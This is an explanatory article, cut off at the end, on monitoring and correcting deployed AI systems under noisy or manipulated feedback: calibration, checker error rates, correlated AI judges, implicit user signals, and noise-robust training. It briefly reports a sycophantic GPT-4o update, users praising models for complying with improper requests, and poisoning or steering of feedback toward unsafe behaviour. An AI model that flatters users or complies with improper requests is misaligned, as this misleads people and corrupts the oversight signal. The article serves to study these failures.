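# Correcting and monitoring deployed AI systems when the feedback is noisy, biased or manipulated

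## What a correction loop is and how its feedback goes wrong

A deployed AI system is one that people already rely on, such as a hospital score that estimates which patients will return within a month, a chatbot that answers customers, or an agent that edits code. A *correction loop* is the repeated cycle in which the system acts, someone collects evidence about its performance, and the developers change the system in response. *Feedback* is any of that evidence, from a medical record to a thumbs-up. It can disagree with the *true outcome*, which is whether the output was in fact right. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released and then withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update that trial users had liked (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025).

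Much of machine learning theory assumes that examples arrive independently of the model's current behavior. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, point out that deployment breaks this assumption because users react to the model. Developers therefore get evidence about the answers the system gave but little or none about the alternatives.

### One answer's way round the loop

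Suppose a software company runs a support assistant built on a language model. A customer asks whether she can still get a refund after 20 days. The assistant's output is "yes", with a stated confidence of 90%. She clicks thumbs-up. Nine days later the billing department rejects her claim because the limit is 14 days.

The company now has two conflicting pieces of evidence and needs a verdict. A *checker* is whatever gives an output a verdict of good or bad. It can be the customer, an employee who reads the transcript, a test suite, or a *judge*, which is a language model that does the grading. The verdict is "good" if the company counts thumbs and "bad" if it waits for billing. A "good" verdict means the next correction will make the wrong answer more likely. Either way, the company corrects the system and then checks it again, because a change that fixes refunds may break something else.

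The correction can act in several places. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With retrieval, the weights stay the same and developers add the refund policy to a store of documents that the system searches before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the method, lists as one advantage that people can inspect and revise such knowledge directly. A *guardrail* is a filter or rule outside the model, which might hold back every answer that promises money. One guardrail model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a written policy each time it is used, so a developer can change the rule by editing text instead of training a new classifier.

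Recalibration changes only the confidence. It might turn the 90% into 70%, low enough for the company to send the question to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that adjusting just one parameter, the "temperature", was often the most effective way to recalibrate neural networks. Finally, rollback puts an earlier version of the system back into service.

| Correction | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
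| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | From hours to months | Return to earlier weights, losing whatever else the update taught |
| Retrieval | The next question after someone writes the entry | Edit or delete the entry |
| Guardrail | At once for a written rule, longer for a trained classifier | Switch it off or reword it |
| Recalibration | Quick to compute, but only once enough outcomes have come in | Restore the old parameter |
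| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Release the update again |

The range for retraining is wide because companies differ so much. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a full turn of the loop takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts them into *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase, computes new weights, runs its test suites, and deploys the result if nothing has become significantly worse. Its engineers describe the signal as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. The speed is also a risk, because the loop can act on a wrong verdict within hours. None of the corrections in the table gives the customer her refund.

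### Calibration

The company in the example uses stated confidence to decide which answers a person should see, so the stated confidence has to match how often the answers are right. This match is called *calibration*. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. An invented record of 300 answers shows how to check calibration.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual frequency |
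| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The system is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one. These errors cancel out over all 300 answers, where its average confidence and its success rate are both 70%. A developer therefore needs to check calibration within each confidence band, because comparing only the two averages would reveal nothing wrong.

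Calibration also differs from accuracy. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects both, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the random guesser scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 language models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation and asked for a probability with each answer. Five of the 15 scored worse than the random guesser. The paper's headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds because the two models tied at 0.103 to three decimals.

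Calibration also determines whether a medical risk model's estimate of "20% risk" can guide treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called it the Achilles heel of predictive analytics.

### Kinds of feedback and the ways they fail

The labels in that table's "correct" column can come from several sources. Recorded outcomes, such as a readmission or a rejected claim, are closest to the truth but tend to arrive late. Ratings arrive immediately, but few users leave them. User behaviour provides plenty of data, but it needs interpreting. Cursor, for example, tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Automated tests are consistent but cover only the cases their author thought of. AI judges are cheap enough to grade everything, but they have their own biases.

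These sources also differ in how much information they provide. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents that learn from feedback without any change to their weights, separates feedback that only signals success (a customer confirms that the problem is solved, a later check passes, a reviewer signs off) from feedback that supplies the right answer after the work is done. Braverman and colleagues proved that, in their idealised version of the loop, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to *d*, a measure of the task's complexity, when each correction includes the right answer. When users only flag an answer as wrong, and there are *k* possible answers, the number of rounds can grow as *d* × *k* × log *k*, even if every flag is truthful.

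Flags are often untruthful or inaccurate. Some mistakes are *random error*, such as when a grader occasionally clicks the wrong button. The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. *Systematic error* stays constant or varies predictably on repetition. Customers who are polite about bad answers produce it, and so do AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers by swapping the order of the answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one, changed 14.7%.

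Evidence can also be late or missing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists delayed, costly and unavailable labels among the barriers to monitoring. One participant in the workshops behind the report warned that users ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. If a system succeeds with 80 out of 100 customers, and a tenth of the satisfied customers respond but half of the dissatisfied ones do, the company receives 8 good reports and 10 bad ones. Every report is accurate, but the system appears to fail more often than it succeeds.

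Sometimes the system's own actions change the evidence. If a hospital score flags a patient as high-risk and she stays well because doctors treat her, the record looks like a false alarm. Feedback can also be corrupted by *poisoning*, in which an attacker deliberately gives false feedback to make the system learn something the attacker wants. Poisoning differs from ordinary error because the attacker chooses which cases to corrupt.

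### How good is a checker?

Two numbers describe a checker that issues verdicts of good or bad. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it accepts. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Neither means much alone, since a checker that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate. What counts is the difference, known as Youden's index:

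J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts everything or flips a coin has J = 0. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a bad output than a good one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use J to study the training of language models. They expect the J of automated code tests to fall towards zero as programming problems get harder, because the tests cover less of what can go wrong.

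J also fixes how the approval rate, the share of outputs that the checker accepts, relates to the truth. Let *s* be the true success rate. Good outputs make up a share *s* of the total, and the checker accepts TPR of them. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − *s*, and it accepts FPR of those. Adding the two gives

approval rate = TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*) = FPR + J × *s*

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, so J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A system that succeeds half the time then appears to succeed 55% of the time, because its approval rate is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. A system that always fails still gets 20% approval, and a flawless one gets 90%.

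*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for judges and shows that an imperfect judge typically overestimates the success rate of weak systems and underestimates that of strong ones. The 90/20 checker overestimates when the true success rate is below two-thirds and underestimates when it is above. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* describes a similar pattern in diet research, called the "flattened slope", in which people who eat a lot tend to under-report how much they eat and people who eat little tend to over-report it.

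The checker's errors also shrink measured differences, so an update that raises true success from 50% to 60% raises the approval rate by only 7 points. Calibration checks become unreliable too. If a system is right in exactly 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, this checker approves 83% of them, and a developer who treated approvals as truth would adjust a confidence level that was already correct.

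Anyone who knows the two rates can run the identity backwards:

*s* = (approval rate − FPR) / J

That turns the 55% back into 50%. The correction divides by J, so a weak checker makes it fragile, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. A one-point error in the approval rate becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the estimate when J is 0.7, and ten points when J is 0.1.

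The identity also holds only for the rates at the time. If an update leaves true success at 50% but makes the failures more plausible, so that the checker accepts 40% of them instead of 20%, approval rises from 55% to 65%.

### Why more feedback does not cure systematic error

Collecting more feedback makes up for unreliable graders only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose five graders judge the same output, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time, because three or more graders are rarely wrong about the same output. If all five share a blind spot and make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as for a single grader.

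Real panels of judges lie nearer the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

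where *r* is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes and caps a panel of any size at about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On 51 items all nine were wrong together.

Kohli had deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of those "mistakes" are debatable. But the number of effective votes was 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt.

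Collecting verdicts on more *outputs* makes the approval rate more precise but does not remove its bias. With the 90/20 checker and a system that succeeds half the time, 100 verdicts give an approval rate of about 55%, with a standard error of 5 points, so the true success rate of 50% is still plausible. With 10,000 verdicts, the standard error falls to half a point, but the approval rate stays about 5 points too high. This happens even if each mistake is random, because the checker's two error rates do not cancel out.

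Correcting a systematic error requires a reference, which is a smaller set of cases in which someone establishes the true outcome by a better method. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program gives diet researchers the same advice, since neither averaging nor statistical modelling can correct such an error without one. For an AI system, this means taking a sample of outputs, establishing which are good, and counting how many of the good and bad ones the checker accepted. These counts give the TPR and FPR, and the identity then gives the true success rate. In one of the settings that Lee and colleagues examined, narrowing the uncertainty about that rate to under ten points took about 200 human-checked examples, however many outputs the judge had graded. The sample need not contain the same mix of good and bad outputs as the live system, but the checker has to accept each kind at the same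 rate as it does in live use. If an update changes what the failures look like, someone has to draw and check a new sample.

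## Reading users' reactions as evidence of success or failure

Human-checked samples are expensive, so most of the evidence about a deployed system comes from its users. A few rate the answer, but many more copy it, edit it, ask again, complain or leave. Researchers call these other reactions *implicit feedback*, because the user is doing a task rather than trying to grade the answer. A developer has to judge from each reaction whether the answer succeeded, but each gives only incomplete evidence.

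| Reaction | Usual verdict | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad | Everyone who does not rate |
| Copying an answer or keeping an edit | Good | Satisfied users who had no reason to copy |
| Clicking one of several options | That option is the best | Whether the user looked at the others |
| Repeating the request | Bad | Users who asked vaguely or changed their minds |
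| A correction in words | Bad | Whether other users would agree |
| Thanks | Good | Politeness, and failures the user cannot see |
| Silence | Good, or no verdict | Users who gave up |

### Silence and missing ratings

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also cites earlier work in which frequent requests for ratings made users less satisfied, so asking more often is not an easy way to get more feedback.

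For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the sign was clear, and 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. In the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. A developer who counted silence as success would record most of these failures as good answers.

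The 79% should be read with care because most of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer, so the user never wrote a second message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible drops to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this follows largely from the set-up, since no users were there to react to the new answers.

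Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken.

### Copies, kept edits and clicks

A copied answer is fairly good evidence that the user liked it. An uncopied answer is much harder to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a copy happens only if the user is satisfied and also has a reason to copy. If *s* is the share of satisfied users and *t* is the share of those who copy, then

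copy rate = *s* × *t*

In the terms of the previous section, copying is a checker with a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of *t*, so J = *t*. But *t* depends on the task. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with factual answers and 80% with casual chat, but half of the satisfied users copy a fact and only 5% copy a piece of chat. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%, so chat seems to fail almost every time, even though 79% of the uncopied chat replies satisfied the user.

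Wang and colleagues train two estimators together, one for satisfaction (*s*) and one for the tendency to copy (*t*), and use them to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to have been good. They prove that the training signal is unbiased if those probabilities are right. This condition is demanding because the observed copy rate is only the product of *s* and *t*. If 80% of users are satisfied and half of those copy, the copy rate is 40%, the same as if 50% are satisfied and 80% of those copy. They also simulated the copying in their experiments, using datasets in which the true preferences were known.

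Such signals are safer for comparing two versions of a system on the same kind of traffic, because users' tendency to copy or keep an answer should be about the same for both versions. Cursor compared versions this way for its coding model Composer 1.5. After the update, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

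Clicks on a list are also subject to *position bias*, the tendency of people to choose whatever comes first. *Can You Infinitely Learn with Online RL?* (Dantuluri, 2025) describes GeoSpot Infinity, a website that guesses where a photo was taken. An existing model proposed ten locations, a small added network ranked them, and the user clicked the closest. Each click supplied the reward for training the ranking network while the site was running.

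Over 65% of users clicked the first guess regardless of its accuracy. The reward therefore depended on position, and training made the results worse:

| Choice of location | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The original model's first guess | 2,464 km |
| The best of its ten guesses | 1,276 km |
| First guess after training on clicks | 2,878 km |

The trained ranking was 414 km, or 17%, worse than the baseline. A perfect ranker would have cut the error by almost half, so the list usually contained a better guess, but the clicks did not show which one it was. This was one developer's quick project, and the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error, so the 17% is best read as an illustration.

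Dantuluri later switched to training on pairs, in which the clicked location is treated as better than each one ranked below it. That does not remove the bias, because a careless click on the first guess now produces up to nine false comparisons. Shuffling the list for some users would help, since a location that gets clicks in every position is probably a good one.

### A model that retrains itself every night

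GeoSpot Infinity ran for days, while Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed a small model for up to a year to see what happens when each night's training depends on what the model learned on previous nights.

The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Each day it attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy a product matching a request. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Each night a checker chose the attempts that looked successful, and the model trained on these "lessons". The training changed only a small set of added weights and replayed recent lessons. Kongsilp calls each run a "life" and ran 127 of them across five experiments.

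The first experiment compared checkers. The model began at about 13 out of 100 on an exam of 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on. After 14 days the averages, with the standard deviation between lives, were:

| Checker | Exam score on day 14 |
| --- | --- |
| True outcome | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| The model's own review of its attempt | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
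| The model's own review plus the user's words | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
| No learning | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

Self-judging worked at first. By day 7, the lives that relied on the model's own review averaged 55, close to the 62 reached with the true outcome, and those that also used the user's words averaged 45. Then all nine completed lives declined. Kongsilp ran the version with the user's words for a year to see whether it would recover. It peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of five lives at zero. The life that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. None of the four designs tried for the added weights prevented the decline, though some were meant to protect earlier learning.

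These scores measure a narrow skill, which is completing a purchase. Before training, the model completed one on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After 14 days of learning from true outcomes, it completed one on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In a "collapsed" life, the model had stopped buying.

It is less clear why self-judging decayed. Failed attempts made up between 17% and 47% of the lessons in those lives and are an obvious possible cause, but their share only weakly predicted which self-judging lives did well. The checker was also not the only difference from the true-outcome lives, because only the self-judging lives got second attempts at failed tasks and trained on comparisons between the two attempts.

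### Polite failures and the value of abstaining

Kongsilp then had a second small model give the verdict instead of the model that was learning. Kongsilp froze this judge so that the nightly training could not change it, and showed it the user's request and reaction but not the work. With a customer who reacted plainly, the learner reached 39.7 by day 14 using the first version of the judge, which accepted only zero to seven lessons per life.

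The next experiment used a more lifelike customer, who might complain, reply vaguely, move on without comment or give up politely. In one attempt, the model bought nothing, and the customer wrote "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence. On the first night, three of the five lives each learned from between one and three exchanges in which the customer gave up politely. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

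A few mistakes can do this because a weak model gives its checker mostly failures to misread. Using the rates from the previous section,

share of failures among lessons = FPR × (1 − *s*) / approval rate

A hypothetical classifier of users' reactions accepts half of a model's good attempts as training examples, along with 5% of its bad ones. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, about 6% of the accepted examples are failures. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 47% are. The same classifier is therefore far more dangerous on the first night of training, when the model succeeds less often, than it is later, and it becomes dangerous again if the model gets worse.

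The third version could *abstain* more readily. It first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, which excluded thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. It judged how good the result was only if the verdict was clear. On recorded reactions from the earlier lives, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also cut the share of plain acceptances that the reader recognized from 70% to 59%.

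Four of the five lives were then at 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-outcome lives. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to zero.

Even with abstaining, the four good lives had faded to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the true-outcome lives averaged 62. Failures still made up only 2–10% of the four lives' lessons, but these lives received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome lives. The natural explanation is that they had too few lessons, though the first reader's lives had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp suggests restricting a true-outcome life to two lessons a day, which would settle the question, but has not run that test.

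### What the user cannot see

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database while a second language model plays the customer. Unlike the WebShop customer, who always knew whether the purchase was right, this customer saw only the conversation and so did not always know whether the agent had made the right changes.

The customers often thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. Their thanks were sincere and the reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models that Kongsilp tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, saw its success rate on exam tasks fall from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Reading reactions better would not help here, because the customers lacked the information to judge the result, as did the customer in the refund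 example when she clicked thumbs-up. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and elsewhere combining it with signals that someone can verify. For example, a company could check its database to see whether the agent cancelled the flight.

Bad verdicts do not explain the whole fall, because lives that learned from true outcomes also dropped, from 23% to 13%. These lives got about three quarters of their correct lessons from airline tasks, where the small models succeed most often. They improved at airline tasks but got worse at telecom tasks, which they never practised. With three lives in each group, the overall difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference on airline tasks, 2% against 35%, is clearer.

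Across the 97 two-week WebShop lives that learned at least once, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Excluding the lives that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since every life starts from about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives that used a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

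It is unclear how far this carries over to commercial systems. The models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one may be better at judging itself. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp had the WebShop customer give up politely half the time when the model bought nothing. Real users may be less generous. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found praise or satisfaction in only 1.25% of the user messages in WildChat. The third reader also had an advantage, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the customer's polite give-up.

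Larger models can also misread polite reactions. Qwen3-32B, which supplied the training labels for the third reader, mistook half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones for approval, although it had written them itself.

### Complaints that explain what to fix

Kongsilp's readers mainly used a reaction to decide whether an attempt was worth copying. Users' complaints can also show how to repair the answer, and they are far more common than praise. Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat retried an earlier request with added feedback or clarification, while 4.8% only repeated the request. After the fifth turn of a conversation, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages.

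In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were sceptical that developers can make good use of users' reactions. Feedback is hard to find. In conversations that people had labelled message by message, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Even genuine praise was doubtful evidence of success, because some users praised the model for going along with improper requests.

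Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. Training on the rewrites gave mixed results. For Mistral-7B on WildChat data, using the complaints instead of rewriting from scratch raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But it lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, from 51.7 to 31.8.

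Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that its poor reputation is partly due to the judges. They planted four kinds of errors in answers to 500 hard questions. For instance, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Saying only that something was wrong also helped, but less.

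They repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations:

| Model improving the answer | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Next they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revised answers was better, or whether they tied. They looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so the right choice was known. On the real complaints, the judge chose correctly in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. Answers revised without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favor. Models were also worse at judging problems they could not fix unaided. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash was 72% accurate as a judge on errors it had needed feedback to fix and 88% accurate on the others.

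The evidence from planted errors is convincing because the error is known and human checks mostly agreed with the automatic verdict on whether a revision had fixed it. The agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the real complaints it was only 0.24, so the 34% and 54% figures are uncertain. That check also tested whether the new answer addressed the complaint, so an answer that obeyed a mistaken user would pass. Many complaints should not change the system for everyone. Before the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the complaints they had collected because they reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

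A simpler reason for some of the judge's errors is that it was given the question and the two answers but not the complaint. Liu and colleagues tested their automatic scorer with and without the complaint, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The scorer preferred the rewrite that used the complaint in 19% of cases when it was not shown the complaint and in 48% when it was. Withholding the complaint therefore hid much of the rewrite's benefit, but even when shown the complaint, the scorer did not favor the rewrite over starting again with a stronger model.

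Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them. Jin and colleagues took that further step, and their results suggest that users' comments help modestly. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite answers using users' comments, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Training raised the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's old ones from 32.5% to 52.0%. A control that rewrote the answers without the comments reached 46.3%, so the comments themselves account for about 6 of the roughly 20 points gained. In a separate comparison, removing the reward model that filtered out poor rewrites cut the gain from 23.4 points to 2.5.

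*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' reactions without a separate verdict on each one. The method computes the probability of each word in the model's answer, then recomputes it with the user's next message in view. If the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the explanation after the "yes" becomes less probable, and training pushes the model away from it. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and training barely changes the model. The method therefore mostly ignores irrelevant reactions, without anyone having to define what a clear verdict is.

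Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected for feedback. This improved all five of the paper's main benchmark scores, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected collection ended after one answer, leaving no user reaction for the method to learn from. The researchers also warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from one that a user writes to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

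## Training on feedback that contains mistakes

Some wrong verdicts get into the training data no matter how carefully a developer reads users' reactions. This section considers honest mistakes, such as a grader's slip or an error in an answer key. Developers can adjust training to allow for these mistakes if they occur at random and their rate is roughly known. This is harder when the same question has the same wrong answer every time the model sees it.

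### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A predictive model learns by reducing its *loss*, which measures how badly its prediction fits the label (the answer recorded in the training data). If the label is wrong, the loss is wrong too, but *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to compute a loss from unreliable labels that is still right on average.

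Take a model that predicts whether an output is good. Let L(good) be the loss its prediction would incur if the output were good, and L(bad) the loss if it were bad. The developer wants a corrected loss, C, that depends only on the label but averages out to the true loss. If the output really is good, the checker labels it "good" with probability TPR, so C has to satisfy

TPR × C(good) + (1 − TPR) × C(bad) = L(good)

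If the output is bad, the checker labels it "good" with probability FPR, so

FPR × C(good) + (1 − FPR) × C(bad) = L(bad)

Solving the two equations gives

C(good) = [(1 − FPR) × L(good) − (1 − TPR) × L(bad)] / J

C(bad) = [TPR × L(bad) − FPR × L(good)] / J

The correction takes the loss on the given label, subtracts part of the loss on the opposite label, and divides by J (TPR minus FPR) to restore the scale.

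Suppose the checker flips 20% of labels each way, so J = 0.6, and the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A prediction that agrees with the label then has a corrected loss of (0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.6 = −0.33, and one that disagrees has (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0) / 0.6 = 1.33. A right prediction agrees with 80% of labels, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.33) + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0. For a wrong prediction the average is 1. Both averages equal the original losses, as intended. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original never is. The negative values offset the loss that right predictions incur when labels are flipped.

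Correcting the loss adds variance. The true loss of a correct prediction is always 0, but its corrected loss takes one of two values 1/J apart. If *e* is the share of labels flipped in each direction, the variance of this corrected loss is *e*(1 − *e*) / J².

| Labels flipped each way | J | Loss if prediction and label agree | Loss if they disagree | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.14 |
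| 20% | 0.6 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| 45% | 0.1 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 24.75 |

Averaging away this noise takes 13.5 times as many labels when 40% are flipped as when 20% are, and 56 times as many when 45% are. At J = 0 the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Natarajan and colleagues proved a guarantee on how close the trained model comes to the best one available, which also weakens as J shrinks because it includes a term that grows as 1/J.

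The correction is unnecessary if the two flip rates are equal and answers are scored only as right or wrong, because it then rescales and shifts the loss without changing which model has the lowest loss. It matters more for stated confidence. A model trained on uncorrected labels learns to predict the label rather than whether the output is good, so with 20% of labels flipped, it would give outputs that are always good an 80% chance of being good.

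Unequal error rates also move the threshold at which the model should predict "good". With the 90/20 checker from the first section, an output that is equally likely to be good or bad receives a "good" label 55% of the time. The model should therefore predict "good" only when it expects that label with a probability above 55%. A simpler method from Natarajan and colleagues builds this threshold into training by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently. It needs one number, which a developer can tune on held-out data. On a synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

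### Preference pairs

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does this without first training a separate reward model. It measures how much training has raised the probability of each answer compared with a frozen copy of the starting model:

gain = log(probability now / probability at the start)

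*p* = σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the gains affect the result. That result, *p*, serves as the model's probability that the label is right, and the loss is −log *p*.

If annotators mix up a fixed share *e* of the pairs, then J = 1 − 2*e*, and the formula of Natarajan and colleagues becomes

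corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × (−log *p*) − *e* × (−log(1 − *p*))] / (1 − 2*e*)

This version is known as robust DPO, or rDPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard each pair pushes on the model under the two methods. In plain DPO the push is 1 − *p*, so it fades as the model starts to agree with the label. In rDPO it is 1 − *p* + *e*/(1 − 2*e*). At 40% flips the extra term is 2, so every pair, including the mislabelled ones, pushes at least twice as hard as any pair can in plain DPO. The pushes from the mislabelled pairs cancel out on average, but only over a lot of data.

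Xu and colleagues object to the fixed rate, because annotators are more likely to slip on some pairs than on others, for instance when the answers are long. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, estimates a separate flip probability *e*ₓ for each pair and trains the model to predict the label that the annotator actually gave, which has probability

(1 − *e*ₓ) × *p* + *e*ₓ × (1 − *p*)

A small logistic model estimates *e*ₓ from how long the answers are, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the language model scores them. Training alternates between this model and the language model.

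The difference is greatest when the model gives a label a low probability. If *p* is 0.1 and the flip probability is 20%, the push is 0.9 in plain DPO, 1.23 in rDPO and only 0.21 in the flipping-aware version. At a flip probability of 50%, the flipping-aware version gives the pair no weight, and above that it trains on the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues tested the methods with a small model, Pythia-1B, on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. These are the shares of clean test pairs on which the trained model picked the better answer, where guessing would give 50%:

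| Flips added to the training data | Plain DPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
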